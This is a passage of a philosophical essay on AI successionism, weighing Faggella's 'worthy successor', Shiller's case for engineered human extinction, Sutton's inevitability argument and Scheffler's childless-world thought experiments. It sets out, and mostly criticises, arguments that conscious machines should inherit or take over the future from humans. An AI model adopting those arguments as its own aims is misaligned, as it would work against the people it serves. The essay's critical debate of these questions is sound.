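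It helps more to ask what the preference allows people to do. Even love for one's family has limits. A judge may not acquit her son because he is her son, and a hospital manager may not move his mother to the front of the queue. Racists have typically wanted this kind of favour from courts, employers and governments. Someone who preferred humans could accept the same limits. She could leave her house to a human cousin rather than to a machine and still want the courts to protect both equally.

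This makes the preference less dangerous but doesn't show that it is justified. We would still think badly of a man who broke no rules but helped only strangers of his own race. If we think better of someone who helps only human strangers when conscious machines need the help just as much, we owe the machines an explanation. The best one may be that all humans go through childhood, age and expect to die. These similarities go beyond biology, but they don't amount to a relationship, and a particular machine might have shared much more of our lives than a human stranger has.

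The comparison with family can even favour machines. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that if AIs owed their existence to us, we would probably have obligations to them that we don't have to human strangers, much as parents have obligations to their children. Matthew Barnett's comparison of AIs with children whose values differ from ours supports a similar conclusion. An engineer who had spent ten years bringing up a conscious machine might have more reason to rescue it than to rescue a human stranger.

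### A multiplier, a permission and a constraint

People who say humans should come first may have different rules in mind. One is a multiplier, which makes each human's interests count for, say, 1,000 times as much as a machine's equal interests. Another is a permission, but not a duty, to favour one's own kind. A third is a constraint against sacrificing a human for the sake of any number of machines.

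The table applies each rule to choices between human and machine lives. Everyone involved has the same amount to lose. Apart from the rule in question, every life counts equally and saving more lives is better.

| The choice | Multiplier of 1,000 | Permission | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human can rescue one human or 500 machines | Rescue the human | Rescue either | Rescue the machines |
| A human can rescue one human or 2,000 machines | Rescue the machines | Rescue either | Rescue the machines |
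| A machine can rescue one human or 500 machines | Rescue the human | Rescue the machines | Rescue the machines |
| A human can save 2,000 machines by killing one human | Kill the human | May refuse | Must not kill |

A multiplier of 1,000 sounds extremely generous to humans, but it only delays the moment when machines outweigh us. With eight billion humans, the moment comes when there are more than:

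8 billion × 1,000 = 8 trillion machines

In a review of three books, including Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe a world close to this. Sebo thinks humans might one day have a duty to live mainly in the service of other beings. The reviewers ask what that would mean, and wonder whether people might end up as janitors and maintenance workers on a planet covered with server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissfully happy AIs.

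If we multiply the number of AIs by the chance that they exist, the servers count as one trillion minds. That is far more than the eight billion humans, so without a multiplier we might have to give up a great deal to keep the servers running. If each human counts 1,000 times, humans count for eight trillion and come first. But the servers outweigh us again once the chance rises above 8%, so our fate would depend on whether an expert put the odds of machine consciousness at 7% or 9%.

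Insects might outweigh us already. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that an average insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that there are about 10¹⁹ insects. Adding up their capacities gives:

10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³, or the equivalent of 10 trillion humans

That is more than eight trillion, so the insects' interests would narrowly outweigh ours even if we multiplied ours by 1,000. If we thought there was only a 10% chance that insects felt anything, their interests would count as one trillion, and ours would outweigh them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that writers on the subject often adopt the principles that lead to such conclusions and then retreat to modest advice. They don't say whether we should accept the conclusions or reject the principles.

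A reader of *It's OK to be biased towards humans* imagined someone simulating a trillion minds, all edited to suffer terribly unless the government adopts a certain policy. The reader called this moral blackmail and proposed giving full moral weight only to minds that evolved naturally and to close copies of them. But that would penalise the simulated minds for what their maker did. Multiplying the weight of human interests would only mean that the blackmailer had to simulate more minds, and a few trillion more could outweigh everyone on Earth.

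With a larger multiplier, it would take more machines to outweigh a human, but the multiplier would be harder to defend. Even a multiplier of 1,000 implies that we should cure one person's toothache rather than the equally bad toothaches of 999 machines. That fits Tegmark's version of the charge, since it treats a pain as less important merely because of who feels it. If humans mattered 1,000 times more, a machine would also have to leave 500 of its friends in a fire to save a human stranger, and few people who prefer humans would expect a machine to agree to that.

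They may therefore have the permission in mind. It fits Williams's claim that humans matter more to us, and it allows machines to say the same about themselves. But if machines take over, they could use the permission to favour themselves, so it protects humans poorly. It also needs a limit. Most people would let a father save his daughter instead of two strangers, but not instead of a million. If we may never let a million strangers die for someone we love, it is hard to see how we could let a trillion conscious machines die for a human we have never met.

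The constraint doesn't weaken as the number of machines grows. Someone who accepted it could agree that a trillion machines matter more in total than one human, and still refuse to kill the human to save them. But many philosophers who accept constraints think such rules give way when enough is at stake. If they are right, a large enough number of machines could override this one. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total effects on well-being, generally reject constraints, because they see no fundamental difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one.

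Even an absolute constraint protects people only from being sacrificed. It doesn't require a rescuer to save the human instead of the machines, and it gives no reason to regret a replacement in which no one is killed.

It also matters whom the constraint protects. If it covers only humans, it forbids killing one human to save a trillion machines but allows killing a conscious machine to save two humans, and Page would have a point in calling it speciesist. But it could cover every person, including machines that qualify as persons. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that many philosophers who believe in rights think that beings with our capacity for conscious deliberation deserve rights at least equal to ours. Musk could then invoke the constraint against killing humans to make room for better minds, and Page could invoke it against enslaving digital minds.

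## The proposal to build a worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs the AI market research company Emerj, thinks people should work out what kind of mind would deserve to take over from them, and then try to build it. He calls such a mind a worthy successor, and in an essay of that name he describes it as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future path of life.

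Larry Page reportedly expected the best intelligence to win a competition for resources. But Faggella told the interviewer John Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, that a worthy successor won't come automatically, and that people shouldn't expect to get one by running the first strong AI they find on an enormous number of chips. He therefore wants countries to coordinate enough to avoid a reckless race.

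### What makes a successor worthy

At a gathering in San Francisco in June 2025, Faggella said that a successor must have two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. Biologists use "autopoiesis" for the way a living cell keeps making its own parts, but Faggella uses it more loosely for a mind's ability to keep evolving and to discover new kinds of experience. He also talks about "potentia", the philosopher Spinoza's term for a thing's power to keep itself in existence. Shapiro (2026), a former believer who now disagrees, writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that, as far as he can tell, potentia means "the spark of life" and Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside.

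Neither trait involves human culture. By this standard, conscious machines would be worthy successors even if they destroyed the museum's violin, as long as they went on to discover joys that no human has felt. A machine that preserved every object for a million years but never wanted anything new would not qualify.

Faggella seems to have left culture out deliberately. He sorts people's hopes for the future into three camps, which he calls preservation, progression and ascension. Preservationists don't want anyone to build anything that goes beyond humanity, including brain implants. The progression camp accepts enhanced brains and strong AI, but mostly as tools, and wants human identity, culture and values to stay at the root of whatever happens. The ascension camp hopes intelligence will rise as far above us as we have risen above our most distant ancestors. Faggella told Koetsier that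 he belongs to the ascension camp, although he thinks it may make sense to stay with progression for a while.

Faggella argues that life has climbed from amino acids to fish to people, that our experience is much richer than an amino acid's, and that experience can presumably become richer than ours by as much again. But an amino acid has no experience at all, so the comparison shows that experience can arise and tells us little about how much better it can get. Faggella could compare us with fish instead. A person watching *Hamlet* surely gets something that a fish would miss, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at exactly the best experiences possible.

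Faggella relies on human experiences to suggest what those better ones might be like. He imagines a small computer that simulates a trillion years of bliss in six hours, and compares the bliss to Shakespeare writing his best sonnet, falling in love and eating ice cream, all multiplied by a thousand. So he draws his examples of value from human culture, even though he doesn't ask the successor to preserve it.

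According to Faggella, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, is open to an eventual ascension but wants it to be gradual and to keep some human core of values. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, thinks that posthuman value doesn't count, however great, because it wouldn't be human. He has several children, and for him the continuation of value means the continuation of that bloodline.

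### The symposium in New York

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described the symposium in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

Faggella told the audience that the capacity for experience and moral value is like a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly.

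Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed from the stage. He wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish, and said this option was still open. Faggella called him brave and told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Carson's position is easier to defend if the machines aren't conscious. If they are, as we have been assuming, Page's side seems to have a fair complaint about using them purely as tools for our flourishing. Carson could answer that we should avoid building conscious machines. That would keep AI as a tool, but only as long as people could tell which designs were conscious.

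Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive at all. He said that because AIs have learned from human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on. That consoled him, but learning from our books doesn't guarantee that a machine will care about them. A successor could fully meet Faggella's standard without caring about human culture.

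Samuel says the view is becoming highly influential, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the symposium. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Carson and Samuel were there too. Faggella's own experience suggests that the view has little influence in business, at least. He has interviewed nearly a thousand people about AI, and he told Koetsier that most of those in large companies don't want to discuss what comes after humanity and expect to be taking their children to the lake house in 20 years.

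*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the view appeals to people because they find it painful to believe both that AI is advancing quickly and that it may destroy them, and the pain goes away if they can see their replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may well be why some people become successionists, but a belief adopted for comfort can still be true.

### Does a better mind deserve the future?

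Supporters often ask which beings deserve the future. The biologist Michael Levin, in a passage collected by the critics who run Extinction Bounties, wants us to stop worrying about being edged out and ask "what kind of beings deserve to inherit the future". Faggella's podcast is about the same question, and in his notes to the episode on the AI researcher Joscha Bach he writes of intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". Another episode, *Martin Rees*, introduces the astronomer's belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. Its title includes the claim that we should step aside if the machines are conscious.

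A being could be better than us in several ways, and each could favour a different successor. Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers three. If pleasure is what matters, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a human might deserve much more moral weight. If rationality is what matters, a machine that reasoned about its duties far better than we can might deserve more weight, even if it was rarely happy. If what matters is flourishing in friendship, work, play and thought, neither blissful idleness nor joyless reasoning would be enough. Faggella's two traits perhaps rule out the idle machine, but none of the others.

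Even if a machine successor did matter more than we do, it wouldn't obviously have a right to take our place. A surgeon who saves hundreds of lives may be more important than her neighbour, but that doesn't entitle her to his house. Levin and Faggella need a further principle that greater worth gives a right to inherit, and most of us reject such a principle among humans.

Some critics reply that humans still have the better claim. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that our central nervous system gives us this advantage because it immerses us in the physical world and lets us feel pain, joy and love. He thinks only a being with such feelings can fully appreciate the consequences of its actions, and so be fit to lead. He also thinks a nervous system has to be grown, so even a conscious machine would not qualify. But if a conscious machine could suffer, as we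 have assumed, it would know what suffering is, and Stewart would need to explain why being built rather than grown should disqualify it.

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued that humans should stay in charge because we built society and civilisation. He said AIs might join the conversation, but they would have to recognise it as a human one. Ball calls this "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with his conclusion but criticises him for giving no account of virtue or value to support it.

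In Ball's argument, our achievements entitle us to the future, so human culture has an importance that it lacks in Faggella's. But we inherited most of civilisation from people who are now dead. If we can also inherit their claim to the future through upbringing and education, perhaps machines that learned from the same books could too.

### Sutton and the inevitable

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks we should prepare for succession rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human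 level. And over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last of these is the most doubtful, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. But the differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and humans largely decide what happens to chimpanzees' forests. The claim that humanity lacks a common will may be too pessimistic, because countries have sometimes agreed to give up a technology without a world government.

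Even if Sutton is right on every point, an inevitable event can still be bad. Death is inevitable, but we don't usually conclude that we should welcome it. Sutton also argues that we can choose how to regard the machines. We can think of them as strangers and be horrified, or as our offspring and be proud of bringing about a great transition in the history of the universe, from things that copy themselves to things that minds design. This is close to Robin Hanson's case for treating AIs as descendants, and it has the same weakness, because pride is appropriate only if the offspring turn out well.

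Sutton's conclusion is also broader than the word "succession" suggests, because he expects power to pass either to AIs or to AI-augmented humans. Those are very different futures for anyone who cares about human beings, and his four reasons give no basis for choosing between them.

Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that David A. Price, writing in the Wall Street Journal, calls technologists with similar views "cheerful apocalyptics". Their cheerfulness makes more sense if you think the future is worth having no matter who lives in it. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued much more carefully for something like this view.

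### Shiller's argument for replacement

In "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017), Shiller concludes that we should arrange our own extinction. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. If we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. Before very long, we will probably be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.
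3. We could choose traits that would make their lives significantly better than human lives.
4. The planet's resources are limited, so whatever humans use can't support those better lives.
5. Our species could come to an end at a comparatively small cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So we should engineer our extinction and devote the planet's resources to making the better creatures.

The proposal could be carried out without anyone dying early, if people stopped having children. This is how we imagined the last humans disappearing in the peaceful version of Page's future. Shiller's argument rests only on the ordinary thought that we should leave things better for those who come after us, and the claim that they needn't be human. It doesn't require the universe to have a purpose or intelligence to have a destiny.

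A critic who dislikes the conclusion has to reject one of the five premises or show that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

The premise that we could choose the creatures' traits is currently easy to challenge, because developers shape today's models by training them and regularly find traits that nobody chose. This is an objection to replacing ourselves soon, but it would disappear if engineering improved. Anyone who thinks that replacement would be wrong even if it went perfectly therefore needs a different objection.

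There is also a risk that the creatures would feel nothing. We have set this aside, but people who were really deciding whether to die out couldn't. Suppose a machine's life would be ten times as good as a human life if the machine was conscious, and worth nothing if it wasn't. If p is the chance that it is conscious, replacement has the higher expected value whenever:

p × 10 > 1, so p > 10%

Somebody who followed this rule would replace humanity on an 11% chance, and accept an 89% chance of a planet where nobody felt anything. If the machines' lives could be a million times as good, a chance slightly above one in a million would be enough. Most people would find this reckless. They could accept every premise about the machines' possible happiness and still refuse to gamble the whole future on it.

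The premise about limited resources seems safe, but it supports less than Shiller wants. Suppose the planet's resources are divided into 100 equal shares, and each share produces 1 unit of well-being if humans use it and 10 if machines do.

| Who uses the planet | Total well-being |
|---|---|
| Humans use everything | 100 |
| Humans use 1%, machines use the rest | 991 |
| Machines use everything | 1,000 |

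Nearly all the improvement comes from making room for machines, not from eliminating the last humans. Keeping a small human population would reduce total well-being by 0.9%, and by far less if the machines could use energy from beyond the Earth. A strict maximiser would still give the last 1% of resources to machines, because they would get 10 units of well-being from it and humans only 1. But if we reject only the part of Shiller's conclusion that eliminates those last humans, we have still agreed to give up most of the planet.

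People who wanted children might not consider their own loss small, and the last generations might also become discouraged about projects they had expected others to finish.

The weakest step in the argument may be the last, which moves from a strong moral reason to do something to the conclusion that we should do it. There may also be strong reasons against it. You have a strong reason to give a stranger one of your kidneys, but few people think you must. G. A. Cohen argued that we have a reason to keep good things that already exist. That reason would presumably apply to a species too, and it covers human beings and, separately, the things they have made. It need not be decisive, but Shiller would have to show that machines' lives would be so much better than ours that they outweighed the loss of everything valuable in human beings.

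### A successor that carries our value

Faggella and Shiller value successors for the lives those successors would lead. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want one that would preserve humanity's value. They believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should protect humanity from extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus one day brings us to the brink, they think it might be useful to have a successor that could preserve this value and hand it down.

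The proposal is to build silicon machines that inherit a human way of thinking and a human orientation to the world. Engineers would give an AI the widest possible knowledge and train it to have the dispositions typical of human beings. They wouldn't copy anyone's mind into a computer, which the proposal's proponents consider difficult. The machines would be a last resort for a species that was dying anyway, so the proposal doesn't support replacing a healthy one.

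Someone would have to choose those dispositions, which is hard because envy and cruelty are as typical of human beings as generosity. Robots with all of our dispositions might repeat our wars, while robots with only the admirable ones would be better than us but less like us. The admirable robots might also be worse at carrying on our culture, since a robot that had never felt jealous could memorise *Othello* and still find the plot baffling.

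People would also disagree about which dispositions were admirable. A committee in London in 1850 would probably have built robots that shared its views on empire and the place of women, and we have no reason to think that later generations would find our own committee's choices less embarrassing. Our committee could leave the robots free to revise their values, as our great-grandchildren will be, but then it couldn't be sure that they would hand down the value it had built them to carry.

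In a published commentary, the philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether value could emerge from the creation of successor beings. Many people link intrinsic value to sentience. If they are right, robots that felt nothing could have at most instrumental value, and they would have to be useful to somebody to have even that. They might look after frozen embryos until the Earth recovered, or keep a museum open for visitors from another planet. If no embryos were thawed and no visitors came, the robots would be preserving our value for no one's benefit.

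Making the robots conscious would solve this problem but create another. They would then have interests of their own, and we would have brought them into existence to do a job for us. Parents sometimes have a child partly to inherit the family firm, and most of us think the child may still choose another career. A conscious robot might similarly want to leave the museum. We could design it never to want to leave, but it would be abuse for a parent to do that to a child.

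Someone who values a successor only for its own life has no objection if it leaves human culture behind, while valuing it only as a carrier of that culture gives no reason to care whether it is happy. Most of us would probably want a successor that is happy and carries on our culture, but we might get neither, since the happiest machines could be the ones least interested in us.

### Value to whom?

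Samuel's main objection to the successionists is that value is always value to someone. When they claim that we should make way for a more valuable species, she asks to whom it would be more valuable. She argues that nobody assigns value from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to humans. Bernard Williams said much the same in defending our preference for our own species.

If the universe doesn't value anything, we can't serve it by building more intelligent systems. This is a good answer to people who think they are doing so. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technology, describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

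It is a weaker answer to Shiller, because a conscious machine would be someone, and its life could be valuable to it. He can appeal to the points of view of the creatures who would enjoy those lives, so he doesn't need a cosmic vantage point. Samuel could reply that these creatures don't exist yet, so nobody will have missed anything if we never build them, whereas people alive now have a great deal to lose.

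That reply would undermine Shiller's first premise, but it raises another problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large decisions also change who is born. Suppose a government chooses cheap, dirty energy instead of clean energy. People take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. After 200 years, nobody alive would have existed under the clean policy. Those people live on a spoiled planet, but they can't say that the dirty policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. If we owe nothing to people who would exist only if we chose differently, it is hard to explain why the government should have chosen clean energy. And if we do have a reason to bring better-off people into existence instead, Shiller can ask why that reason applies only to humans.

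Samuel concedes that the successionists are right that humans won't look the same in a million years and that we will have to decide which changes to accept. She thinks classical humanism offers no good way to decide. Pope Leo XIV has written that we have a duty "to remain profoundly human", which in her view amounts to allowing technology that cures disease and refusing technology that enhances us. But diet reshaped our jaws after people took up farming, and algorithms are now reshaping our attention, so there is no fixed human being to preserve. She quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the old formulation "the naive version of humanism", and she wants a new one that addresses what we should become.

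Such a humanism might start from an idea that Vallor takes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset in *The AI Mirror* (2024), that human beings have no finished nature and have to keep making themselves. A humanist could then judge a change by whether people chose it freely and could still change course afterwards. A brain implant that its owner could switch off might pass, but the biologist's merger would fail because it would be run by an AI that controlled its own evolution and took only a select few along.

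Replacement would fail too, because it would be the last choice humans ever made. Faggella might answer that a successor that kept evolving would continue to make itself, with far more options to choose from. To resist this, a humanist would have to say that it matters that humans do the choosing, and she would again have to justify preferring our own kind. But she would at least have a reason to distrust any plan, including Faggella's, in which a small group chooses for everyone.

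### Dying out and being gone

The philosopher Émile Torres, one of the successionists' most persistent critics, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres describes people who think extinction is bad only if it comes about in a bad way, for example through suffering or early death. Others think something further is lost once we are gone, even if nobody suffered on the way. A third group thinks the world would be better without us. Torres leans towards the first view.

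Torres can condemn a plan in which machines kill everyone without deciding whether the resulting world would be good, because the machines' happiness afterwards would do nothing for the victims. Torres has less to say against Shiller's version if everybody chose to stop having children and lived well to the end. Anyone who still objects must believe that our being gone is a further loss. Torres's strongest reply is that eight billion people will never all make the same choice, so in practice somebody would have to force or deceive many of them.

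The statistician Olle Häggström, who helped to write the letter asking a superintelligence to spare us, has also written against those who welcome the end of humanity. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that Häggström and Samuel describe the problem in a way that focuses on people who want separate machines to displace us and obscures a much larger group who reject that idea but still want posthumans to take over. They hope to become the posthumans themselves, by enhancing their bodies, merging with machines or moving their minds into computers.

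One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, who has argued that we will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Another is Dario Amodei, who wrote that digital human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". That is thin evidence that Amodei wants humanity replaced, and Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say so in public. Torres's case depends on the prediction that ordinary humans would soon disappear, whatever anybody had intended, because they would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. Torres calls the hope that both could live side by side the "coexistence view", and considers it totally implausible.

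That seems too strong, since a rich civilisation could easily keep some humans if it had a reason to. People who had become posthuman might have a reason that machines lacked, because they would remember being human and might have relatives who were still human. They might also be the best hope for preserving human culture. A woman who had learned the violin as a child and later moved into a computer would have more reason than most machines to want the violin preserved.

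Whether she would be a survivor of humanity or part of its replacement depends on what we mean by "human", which is easy to leave vague. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk, who had once told Page that he was pro-human, posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace us. Musk may have meant that, but he didn't say what should happen to the bootloader afterwards, and most computers keep theirs because they need it each time they start.

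## Samuel Scheffler's childless world, with machines as heirs

Samuel Scheffler has tried to work out how much of what we do depends on other people living after us. He mostly imagines a future with no heirs, but his examples are easy to adapt to one in which the heirs are machines. People who expected machines to replace humanity would still have their own lives to lead, and would have to decide whether it was worth looking for a cure for cancer or starting a cathedral that would take centuries to build.

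### The asteroid and the last children

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks you to suppose that you will live out a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. By "the afterlife" he means only that other people will go on living after we die, since he doesn't believe that the dead live on.

Scheffler thinks we would be profoundly dismayed to learn that an asteroid would destroy the Earth after our deaths. Few of us would be indifferent because we wouldn't be there to see it, or try to work out whether it would prevent more joy than misery. He infers that we care about more than our own experiences and the best total outcome, and that we also want the particular things we value to last.

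Much of the dismay would be about our friends and children, who would die with everyone else. To set that aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which the human race has become infertile and nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. People in this world live out their normal lifespans, but no one will come after them. In the novel, most of them sink into boredom and despair. They lavish attention on dolls and pets, and the government opens porn shops because people are losing interest even in sex.

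Because the novel's story is invented, Scheffler commits himself only to a general claim he calls the afterlife conjecture. The conjecture is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to do them, and care less about how they went.

Cancer research is one of Scheffler's main examples. Success may be a long way off, and a cure would be valuable mostly because it would help large numbers of people for a long time. Researchers willingly work towards cures they don't expect to live to see, but many would probably lose motivation if nobody else would live to see them either. Scheffler suspects that people would also lose interest in work with no practical aim, such as historical research on the Bulgarian army, and perhaps even enjoy a good meal less. He makes exceptions for friendship and relief from severe pain. Games may be another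 exception, because the point of a move such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly square lies entirely within the game and doesn't depend on humanity's survival.

If the conjecture is right, we are less selfish than we tend to assume. Everyone alive today will die, and we don't treat that as a crisis. But we would regard it as a catastrophe if nobody came after us, even though the people who would have lived would be strangers to us.

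Scheffler finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity calmly if robots could look after the last generation in old age. This is his answer to the objection that the fear may be selfish, since the last generation would otherwise have nobody to care for them.

### Would people really lose heart?

Scheffler's lectures became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, which includes replies by four other philosophers. One of them, Susan Wolf, doubts that the despair would be justified. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepts that the news would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it" and go on making beautiful things, gaining wisdom and helping one another.

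Wolf and Scheffler discuss Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh because that is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after the boy's death. Wolf thinks Alvy should do his homework in either case.

Who is right may depend on the activity. A cure for cancer that nobody lives to use has lost most of its value, however people feel about it. But a performance of Bach's Chaconne lasts a quarter of an hour, and it is hard to see why it would be worth less because nobody will play the piece in 200 years. Scheffler is unsure about cases like this. His conjecture predicts how people would react, and he accepts that their reaction might be mistaken.

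Scheffler has a good argument that people want there to be heirs, not just to believe that there will be some. Suppose a drug could make the last people believe, falsely, that humanity would continue. They wouldn't expect the drug to make their work worthwhile again. By the same reasoning, a belief that machines will love our music would be no better than the drug if the machines were going to ignore the music.

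Harry Frankfurt, another commentator, questions whether the wish for humanity to continue is as generous as it looks, since natural selection may have given it to us. Scheffler replies that natural selection may explain parental love too, and that this doesn't make the love any less real. The wish's origin could still matter here, because if we evolved to want human descendants, machines might not satisfy that wish even if they excelled at human arts such as playing the violin.

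Seana Shiffrin's reply, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, broadly accepts the conjecture but explains the despair differently. People can cope with losing some valuable things, and with later generations valuing other things. She thinks doomsday is dispiriting because valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons", and because nobody would be left to value anything. She would be less troubled if another rational species came after us and appreciated what we had valued and why, even if every human had died.

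### Four reasons to care about people we will never meet

In *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), Scheffler asks why we should care what happens to people long after our deaths. According to a review by Greaves, Scheffler thinks the broadly utilitarian answer makes our concern look like only a moral duty, driven by sympathy. He offers four other kinds of reason to care.

Reasons of love come from our attachment to humanity itself. Reasons of interest come from our stake in the future, because much of what we do would lose value if humanity soon died out. Reasons of valuation come from caring about particular things, such as a tradition of music, and so wanting somebody to keep them going. Reasons of reciprocity come from the mutual dependence between us and future people, who need us to leave them a habitable world and whose existence gives our projects a point.

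Scheffler has in mind a chain of human generations, each born to the one before. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, replies that Scheffler's reasons of interest, valuation and reciprocity depend more on culture than on human descent. He imagines that aliens kidnap everyone in Calgary and raise their descendants without any knowledge of our culture. We might still send the descendants parcels out of kindness or love for our species. But they would have no part in our projects, so Scheffler's other reasons would no longer apply to them.

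### Devoted machines and indifferent machines

Crocker also adds heirs to the childless world. When the youngest people are in their seventies, a band of aliens crash-lands on Earth. The aliens have few books or pictures of their own and eagerly take up ours. They argue with the old people about whether Hamlet was really mad, and one of them helps a man called Bob with his beer bottle cap collection. Crocker thinks the last humans might still regret dying out, but less than if their culture were dying with them. He then replaces the aliens with artificial intelligence and says that our reaction would depend almost entirely on whether we thought it could be conscious.

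We have assumed that Crocker's machines are conscious, so they should be a comfort. We can call them the devoted machines, because they continue our science, music and arguments. To test whether consciousness is enough, we can add our own variation, the indifferent machines, which are just as conscious, numerous and happy but take no interest in anything we made.

Love for humanity gives us no reason to prefer devoted machines to indifferent ones, unless we count machines as human. Scheffler's other reasons favour the devoted machines. The last composer could write for an audience that will exist, and she and her listeners would depend on each other. The indifferent machines might need her generation to leave them a working power grid, but they wouldn't value her symphonies. Her only reason to care about them would be that their lives could go well or badly, which is a good reason but the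 one Scheffler thought incomplete.

Scheffler considers nonhuman heirs in a footnote. He supposes that a new species of persons appears on Earth just as humans disappear. If we only want somebody to share our values and continue our ways of life, he writes, nonhuman persons "might do just as well", and humans without our values would be no help. But he thinks we also hope humans will survive, even though their values will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always welcome. The new species might provide some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history was related to ours.

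He also doubts that it could give us what he calls a personalized relation to the future. If people we love outlive us, the future is like a party we had to leave early. Otherwise it is more like a gathering of strangers. Machines might do better than a species that appeared overnight, because the youngest humans could live among them for 80 years or more. The machine that nursed the last old woman might have known her since she was young, and it could miss her when she died. Scheffler's robot nurses presumably couldn't, since he describes them only as preprogrammed caregivers. But even a machine that was fond of her could have no interest in her books.

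In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2016) thinks we have reason to abhor the end of humanity because we are attached to its future, not because contributing to it gives our lives meaning. If he is right, this kind of attachment matters more, and knowing that machines will use our work might be little comfort if we feel nothing for them.

### Cancer, a cathedral and a language

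How much the machines would help the last humans also depends on what the humans were working on. If this year's babies were the last, some of them might still need a cure for cancer a century from now, and cancer would be common in the ageing population until then. After the last humans died, the devoted machines, unlike the indifferent ones, could finish working out why cells turn cancerous, and might even treat dogs, though they would not get cancer themselves. That would restore the point of the research as science, but not as human medicine.

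An unfinished cathedral is easier to hand on. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and stopped in the sixteenth century, leaving a tower half-built. Work resumed in 1842 and finished in 1880, following the medieval plan for the west front but using an iron frame in the roof. So heirs with different tools and ideas can complete a cathedral after a gap of centuries. The devoted machines could do the same, while the indifferent machines would leave it unfinished. If the last masons wanted a magnificent building, the devoted machines would give them one, but they might not get a place where people would pray, because the machines could carry on our arguments about God forever without worshipping him.

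A language is never finished, but it needs speakers. The devoted machines could joke, quarrel and write poems in Welsh long after the last human speaker had died. Their Welsh would go on changing, as living languages do, and the word for toothache might come to mean something else. They could continue Welsh more fully than they could continue cancer research. This would still disappoint someone who had taught Welsh to hold a community of Welsh people together. If the machines were indifferent, Welsh would survive only in books and recordings, as Ubykh, a language of the Caucasus, has since its last fluent speaker died in 1992.

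In all three examples, the last people are in roughly the same position as those in Scheffler's scenario, because the machines are indifferent and nobody will take over their work. But an engineer trying to make machines' lives happier would still have good reason to continue.

### Debts to the dead

The last people might also owe something to those who lived before them. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even if everyone agreed to let humanity die out, they would wrong the earlier people who gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for future generations. This is an objection to the peaceful replacement we imagined earlier, in which people freely stopped having children and nobody alive had any complaint.

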